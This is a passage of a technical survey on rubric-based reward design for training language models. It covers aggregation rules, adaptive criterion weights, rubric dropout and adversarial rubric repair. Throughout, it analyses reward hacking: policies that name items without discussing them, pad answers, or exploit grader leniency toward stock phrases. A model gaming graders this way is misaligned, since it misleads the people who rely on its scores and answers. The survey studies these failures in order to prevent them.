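where q is the estimated probability that the prerequisite holds and λ is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't. With q = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, the dependent criterion keeps 28% of its credit. These scores come from rubrics, so they are closer to coverage than to appropriateness, but people also preferred the softer rule's answers to the plain sum's in 72.9% of comparisons without a tie. Part of the benefit is available without a new aggregation. Across two policies and three benchmarks, writing the prerequisites into the criteria and keeping the sum raised the average from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for the softer rule.

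For reward models that give continuous scores, *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) proposed summing log σ(r − r_ref) over the properties being judged, where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula and r_ref is the score of an acceptable answer. If the judgments are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good in every respect. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the acceptable answer on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw rewards have the same total, but the first answer has an 81% chance of succeeding on both properties and the second has a 45% chance.

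*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but sets the whole reward to zero if any essential criterion fails or if two are only partly met. Unlike ProRubric's separate dimensions, this rule prevents points anywhere else in the rubric from offsetting a missed emergency. It also makes the reward depend much more on the grader's verdicts on essential criteria.

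### Length, the KL penalty and imitation

Halving the response limit shortened the answers by 42% but barely changed their appropriateness. Length alone therefore can't explain the loss, especially since ProRubric's answers were longer than the shortened ones and scored almost 10 points higher. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, though, so excess material may have been part of the problem.

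With the weighted sum, KL penalties of 0.005 and 0.01 left appropriateness at 25.8 and 27.9. A penalty of 0.04 restored it to 49.3, but coverage was then only 1.8 points above the untrained model's. ProRubric did better at the middle penalty, with appropriateness of 48.0 and coverage of 30.5. At the strongest penalty, its lead in appropriateness was 4.3 points, short of the 5 points the researchers had required in advance.

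Fine-tuning on RubricHub's ready-made answers, each the best of six by rubric score, produced a policy with an appropriateness of 66.3 and about the same coverage as ProRubric. Answers can evidently still be good after light selection by a rubric, although these results also reflect the quality of the model that wrote the ready-made answers. The policy lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

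The damage from reinforcement learning appeared early. In repeat runs with regular checkpoints, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps, while under ProRubric it was still 50.3. A trial one-sixth as long as the full run, judged on 300 prompts, would have exposed the problem.

### Editing answers before training

The researchers also looked for the incentive without training a model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale.

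| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped verbatim | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

An answer that drops the key advice and names one more item scores higher under the weighted sum. A harmless paraphrase moves the reward by about a point, so the loss of 0.9 is barely distinguishable from noise.

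Grouping removed the gain from naming an item, but it did not create a large penalty for omitting the advice. Deleting the advice lowered the score by 0.2 to 2.2 points across all seven reward designs that the researchers tested this way. If the untrained answers rarely completed a group, they had little group credit to lose. The grader may also have kept giving credit after the deletion, as in Fan and Yoon's test. The new aggregations therefore probably helped more by reducing the reward for easy additions than by penalizing omissions.

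These readings roughly indicate why tripling the critical weights was not enough. If the whole 0.9-point loss came from critical criteria and the 7.3-point gain came from others, the critical weights would have to be multiplied by about 8 before dropping the advice lowered the score as much as naming an item raised it. The researchers did not run the edit test on the reweighted rubric, but a developer could do so for any weights by storing the grader's verdicts on the edited answers.

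Across the seven designs, the gain from naming an item correlates at −0.93 with the trained policy's appropriateness. The correlation depends on the two extremes. The plain sum has the highest gain and the worst policy, while ProRubric with the added criterion has the lowest gain and the best policy (43.1). Among the other five designs, the correlation is about zero, so the test can identify a badly flawed reward but can't rank similar ones.

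Other edits could be added. *RubricRobustness* describes a tool that reverses statements in an answer, removes parts of it or pads it with irrelevant text to test whether a grader detects the damage.

### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The researchers repeated the edits and the training in three other domains. To compare domains, they measured appropriateness with four general criteria: answering the main request first, suiting the user's situation, leaving out unhelpful material and being clear about uncertainty.

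| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance | Change in appropriateness, weighted sum | Change in appropriateness, ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Both edits gained the most reward in medicine, where appropriateness also fell most, but the gains did not predict the order of the other three domains. Naming an item earned no extra reward in science, yet science had the second-largest fall in appropriateness. The researchers explain this fall by pointing to the second edit, which added substance. They say science criteria require real content, such as a derivation, so the policy pads its answers with more of it. But the reward for adding substance was lowest in science and second highest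 in writing, where appropriateness improved.

The researchers do not explain why writing improved. The untrained model scored lowest there, at 38.9 against 45.6 to 52.2 elsewhere, so it had more room to improve. The rubrics also differ. Science averages 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while the other domains have 27 to 32 positive ones. Four domains are too few to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the task.

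It is also unclear whether the science answers got worse overall. Two judges compared answers without seeing a rubric. Among comparisons with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's science answers 1.2% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna preferred them 90.3% of the time. On these prompts, the share of answers free of unhelpful material had fallen by about 35 points, while the share that addressed the main request had risen by 1 point. The judges seem to disagree about whether more complete answers are worth the extra reading. In dialogue, both leaned towards the trained model despite its lower appropriateness. Medicine was the only area where both preferred the untrained model, in 65.7% and 93.6% of comparisons with a clear winner, the same reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues had found.

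ProRubric reduced but did not remove the damage in medicine. Its appropriateness score of 36.8 is still 17.3 points below the untrained model's, and its answers are three times as long. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's medical answers over the untrained model's in about two-thirds of decided comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%. ProRubric also scored slightly lower than the weighted sum (61.1 against 62.9) on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions that rewards broad coverage.

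## Weights that change during training

ProRubric's grouped criteria shift the reward towards whatever the policy still misses, which fixed weights can't do. Other methods keep the weighted sum and recalculate its weights as the policy learns.

### Holding each reward at a chosen level

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2024) presents an early method of this kind. It studies rewards that combine several component reward models and assumes that each component tracks quality only up to a certain level, so training should raise each component to its level and hold it there.

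Finding a target level for the proxy reward requires a trial run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which reimplements the method with a single reward model, describes training policies with PPO and no KL penalty, then plotting their proxy rewards against scores from a gold model. The target θ is the proxy reward at which the gold score peaks.

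The main run keeps the policy close to its starting point while holding each average component reward r̄ₖ at its target θₖ. It does this by maximizing

−KL + Σ μₖ(r̄ₖ − θₖ)

Each μₖ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that adjusts until its constraint holds. The standard update after each batch, with a small step size η, is

μₖ ← μₖ + η(θₖ − r̄ₖ)

If the derivation score averages 0.4 and its target is 0.6, a step size of 0.5 raises its weight by 0.1. Once the average passes 0.6, the weight falls. A multiplier that can go negative will push the score back down, while one that stops at zero only removes the reward for raising it. With a single reward model, the method amounts to tuning the KL penalty until the policy reaches the target, because doubling μ has the same effect as halving the penalty.

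Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between the components strongly affects where these levels lie. Suppose training raises two component rewards by x and y, and true quality by

x + y − ½x² − ½y² − ½xy

The last term represents a fault that the components share, such as giving credit for length. If only one reward rises, quality peaks when that reward has risen by 1. A developer who measured each component's peak separately would set both targets at 1 and gain 0.5 in quality, the same as from raising one reward alone. Targets of 2/3 each would gain 0.67. The developer therefore has to measure the levels in runs that optimize the components together.

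Moskovitz and colleagues also search for the levels within a single run, using a gradient-free optimizer, and report better evaluation results. A higher training score would not show that the method worked, because the method is designed to stop the component rewards from rising. The search also optimizes against whatever evaluation it uses to find the levels, so a fair test of the result needs an evaluation that the search did not use.

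### More weight where the answers differ

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, measured how often a criterion cancels out under GRPO because every answer in the group gets the same verdict. They sampled answers to 1,300 prompts from two untrained policies. For about half the criteria, all the answers to a prompt got the same verdict, and these criteria carried 45% to 51% of the weight. A criterion's human-assigned weight was almost unrelated to whether the answers differed on it.

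Their method, POW3R, multiplies each human-assigned weight by a factor that depends on the grader's verdicts. If a share p of the answers to a prompt pass a criterion, the standard deviation of its verdicts is g = √(p(1 − p)). The factor is

½ + ½ · g/ḡ, limited to between 0.67 and 1.5,

where ḡ is the weighted average of g over the criteria in the same category, such as truthfulness or style. POW3R then rescales the weights so that every category keeps an equal total.

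In this invented example, eight answers to a mathematics problem face three criteria from one category:

| Criterion | Human weight | Answers that pass | g | Factor | Share of weight, before | Share of weight, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid derivation | 5 | 1 of 8 | 0.33 | 1.02 | 50% | 49.5% |
| Justifies each step | 3 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1.29 | 30% | 37.5% |
| Clear layout | 2 | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0.67 | 20% | 13.0% |

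These are the values that the factors approach if the verdicts stay the same. Each pass through the data moves them only a fifth of the way. Suppose the one valid derivation is terse and fails the second criterion. GRPO's rescaling within the group then gives these training signals:

| Answers | Reward, human weights | Reward, POW3R | Signal, human weights | Signal, POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One with a valid derivation | 0.70 | 0.62 | +1.63 | +1.25 |
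| Four that justify each step | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.64 |
| Three with only a clear layout | 0.20 | 0.13 | −1.21 | −1.27 |

The standard deviation of the rewards grows by 12%. Tyagi and colleagues treat a larger standard deviation as a sign of a clearer learning signal, and in their data it grew by 25% to 37%. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels this increase. In this example, the only valid derivation still ends up with less reinforcement, and the four answers that pass the easier criterion end up with more.

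That shift helps if the four justifications are sound. If the grader instead accepted "this follows by a standard argument" as a justification four times, POW3R calculates the same weights and reinforces the phrase more strongly. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that any consistent bias in the verdicts carries over into the weights.

They trained six policies with GRPO, three on questions about images and three on HealthBench. GPT-5.4-nano graded the answers during training, and the more accurate GPT-5.4-mini scored answers to new prompts afterwards. Each HealthBench score below is an average over three runs:

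| Policy | Before training | Weighted sum | Weighted sum, equal categories | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

POW3R also gives categories equal weight, so the fourth column is the fair comparison. Changing the weights during training added 0.8 to 2.2 points on HealthBench and 0.9 to 1.2 points on the image questions. The judge that scored these gains was not used in training, but it is closely related to the training grader and applies the same kind of rubric. The researchers also kept the checkpoint from each run that scored best on validation prompts, which would hide a later decline.

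The paper's claim of faster learning is harder to interpret. On the image questions, POW3R passed a validation score of 46% by step 83, while the equal-category reward took until step 332. Under the published settings, a step covers at most 32 prompts, so by step 83 the run had used at most 2,656 of its 8,000 training prompts. Every factor starts at 1 and changes only after a full pass through the data, so the two rewards should still have been identical. Either chance separated the runs, or the training differed from its published description.

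### Other rules for moving the weights

*Focal Reward* (2026) gives more weight to criteria with more headroom, meaning credit that the policy has not yet earned. In the example above, seven of the eight answers fail the derivation criterion, so this rule would favor it over the justification criterion, the opposite of POW3R's choice. In the paper's experiments, the criteria with the most headroom improved most. But a criterion also has a lot of headroom if the grader keeps rejecting correct answers, and the rule would then give more weight to the grader's mistakes.

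*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) instead changes the weights on a fixed schedule, adding a criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. Fan and Yoon move weight towards groups of criteria that the policy fails, and they also rewrite criteria in response to its errors. They use three stronger judges to score their policies on separate prompts, which is a better check than the training reward. But because they change both the weights and the criteria, the result can't show how much the weights contributed.

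None of these rules can make a criterion informative once every answer passes it. *RuACT* (2026) splits such a criterion into finer ones, so that the answers' scores differ again.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues propose Rubric Dropout, which removes a new random share of each rubric's criteria at each training step and computes the reward from the rest, keeping at least three. The method doesn't try to identify the most useful criteria. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same subset, so their rewards remain comparable.

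Over many draws, the average reward stays close to the original. If the criteria have equal weights and an answer meets six out of ten, it meets 60% of a random subset on average. Unequal weights make this only approximate, but a similar result holds for an answer's lead over its group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If each criterion has a chance f of removal, the average lead shrinks by the factor 1 − f for every answer, and the variance of the lead is

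f(1 − f) · Σ wₖ²δₖ²

where δₖ is the answer's verdict on criterion k minus the group's average verdict.

Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth 1 point each. With half the criteria removed, both lead by 2 points on average, but the first answer loses its whole lead in half the draws, while the second loses it in only one in sixteen. A stock phrase that satisfies one generic criterion is therefore a less reliable source of reward than a better answer. The average reward for the phrase is still positive, though, so dropout doesn't remove the incentive to use it. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

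They trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on RubricHub questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policies' answers to separate questions, using the rubrics of HealthBench's hard subset for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table shows its average scores over steps 400 to 600, after the policies had passed their peak:

| Policy and domain | Full rubric | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
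|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

These gains do not appear in the training scores. For the 8-billion-parameter medical policy, the reward on the full training rubric was 98.0% without dropout and 97.6% with half the criteria removed. The evidence for the gains is stronger than POW3R's, because the judge came from another company and used rubrics that the policy had not trained on.

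The medical results are less certain than those in science. Almost every setting had a single run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria removed. One run scored 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1, just below the policy trained on the full rubric. This 3.1-point difference between runs with identical settings is larger than the medical gain at 8 billion parameters. The gains in science are mostly larger and appear at every size.

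Dropout mainly slows the decline. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter science policy fell 22 points from a peak of 67.5. With dropout removing half the criteria, the policy peaked at 69.8 and fell 16.4 points. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a much better policy than continuing to step 600 with dropout.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken ordinary dropout. If three criteria measure the same thing, removing each with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of size and domain. The 2.8-point gain comes from the later of two pairs of runs, and in the earlier pair ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

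In the same medical experiment, POW3R scored 27.0, below the 28.2 from fixed weights. The share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected was 42.2% with POW3R, the highest of any run, compared with 40.4% under fixed weights. At their best checkpoints, the two policies scored almost the same, 31.0 and 31.2, so POW3R's disadvantage appeared late in training. The researchers suspect that POW3R concentrates weight on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit, as in the example with eight answers.

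This was one run of a modified POW3R. The researchers didn't balance categories, because RubricHub's criteria have none, and they applied new factors immediately instead of moving a fifth of the way toward them. Tyagi worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the result. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found POW3R about 0.9 points better than plain GRPO on average rubric scores. The results could all be right if POW3R speeds up both early progress and the later decline, but no experiment has tested that directly.

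### Repairing the rubric before training

Better weights can't catch a fault that no criterion covers. RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rubric Armor*, looks for such faults before any policy trains on the rubric. A language model writes an answer meant to earn full marks despite a serious defect. If the grader gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three pass without an accepted revision.

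In one of the paper's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, and the revised one also checks the location.

Held-out agreement on nine sets of answer pairs, including RM-Bench, averaged 77.1% for RubricArmor, 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question. Agreement was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote a full-mark answer with no deliberate defect. Most of the gain therefore depended on having a concrete bad answer that passes the current rubric. In one set, the rubrics grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on average, so the improvement didn't come from adding many more checks.

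To see whether the repairs helped in training, the researchers used rubrics for 2,000 questions to train three policies with GRPO. GPT-4.1 then judged the policies on separate benchmarks. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length:

| Policy | Before training | Rubrics written directly | Best other method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
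| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

RubricArmor led in 13 of 15 comparisons across all the benchmarks, including every one adjusted for length or style. Its margin over the best alternative shrank to 0.2 or 0.3 points for the strongest policy. Each policy has only one score on each measure, so the results can't show whether quality had peaked earlier or how long the repairs would keep working as training continued.

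A deliberate search may find some faults early. An attacker can write in one attempt an answer that the starting policy might produce once in 100,000 samples, which best-of-n would almost certainly miss. But a judge has to confirm each defect, so a false derivation that convinces the judge will never trigger a repair. Yang, Zhang and colleagues note that the judge's mistakes can also end up in the revised rubric.

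### Testing a reward that keeps moving

The best-of-n test described earlier works for a repaired rubric with fixed weights, but not for one whose weights change during training, because the reward at step 300 depends on what the policy has learned by then. In the example with eight answers, suppose every answer soon passes the justification criterion but still only one has a valid derivation. POW3R's factors would then move towards values that give the derivation about 69% of the weight, up from 49.5%, so a best-of-n curve drawn before training would have tested weights that no longer apply.

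Constrained RLHF has the same problem, since its multipliers respond to the policy's average scores. A developer could test dropout by running best-of-n on random subsets of the criteria, but that would show only the effect of one round of selection, while any protection from dropout builds up over hundreds of updates with different subsets.

Changing the weights also makes the training reward harder to interpret. In the example, switching from the human weights to POW3R's lowers the average reward from 0.41 to 0.38 even though the answers are the same. Shifting weight towards easier criteria would raise the average, again without any change in the answers. Developers should therefore score every checkpoint with one fixed set of weights, as Tyagi and colleagues and Yang, Guo and colleagues did, and plot those scores beside gold judgments of the same answers.

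Those judgments have to continue throughout the run. Yang, Guo and colleagues' medical policies had similar peaks, and most of the differences between methods appeared later, so a test at step 240 would have missed them. Their schedule required about 30 rounds of judging in a 600-step run. In each round, a model that cost 20 times as much as the training grader judged 1,000 medical answers. A smaller set of prompts would reduce the cost but make the curves noisier.

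Best-of-n is still useful when the weights change during training. At each checkpoint, a developer can sample a new pool of answers, calculate the weights the method would assign to it, and have the gold judge score the answers selected using those weights. This tests the reward that the policy will be trained on next, but the result applies only until the weights change again.

A run with frozen weights is a useful control. *Focal Reward* includes one that keeps the weights calculated at the start. If this run does as well under a gold judgment as the run with changing weights, the benefit came from a better initial weighting, and the developer can use fixed weights, which are much easier to test.
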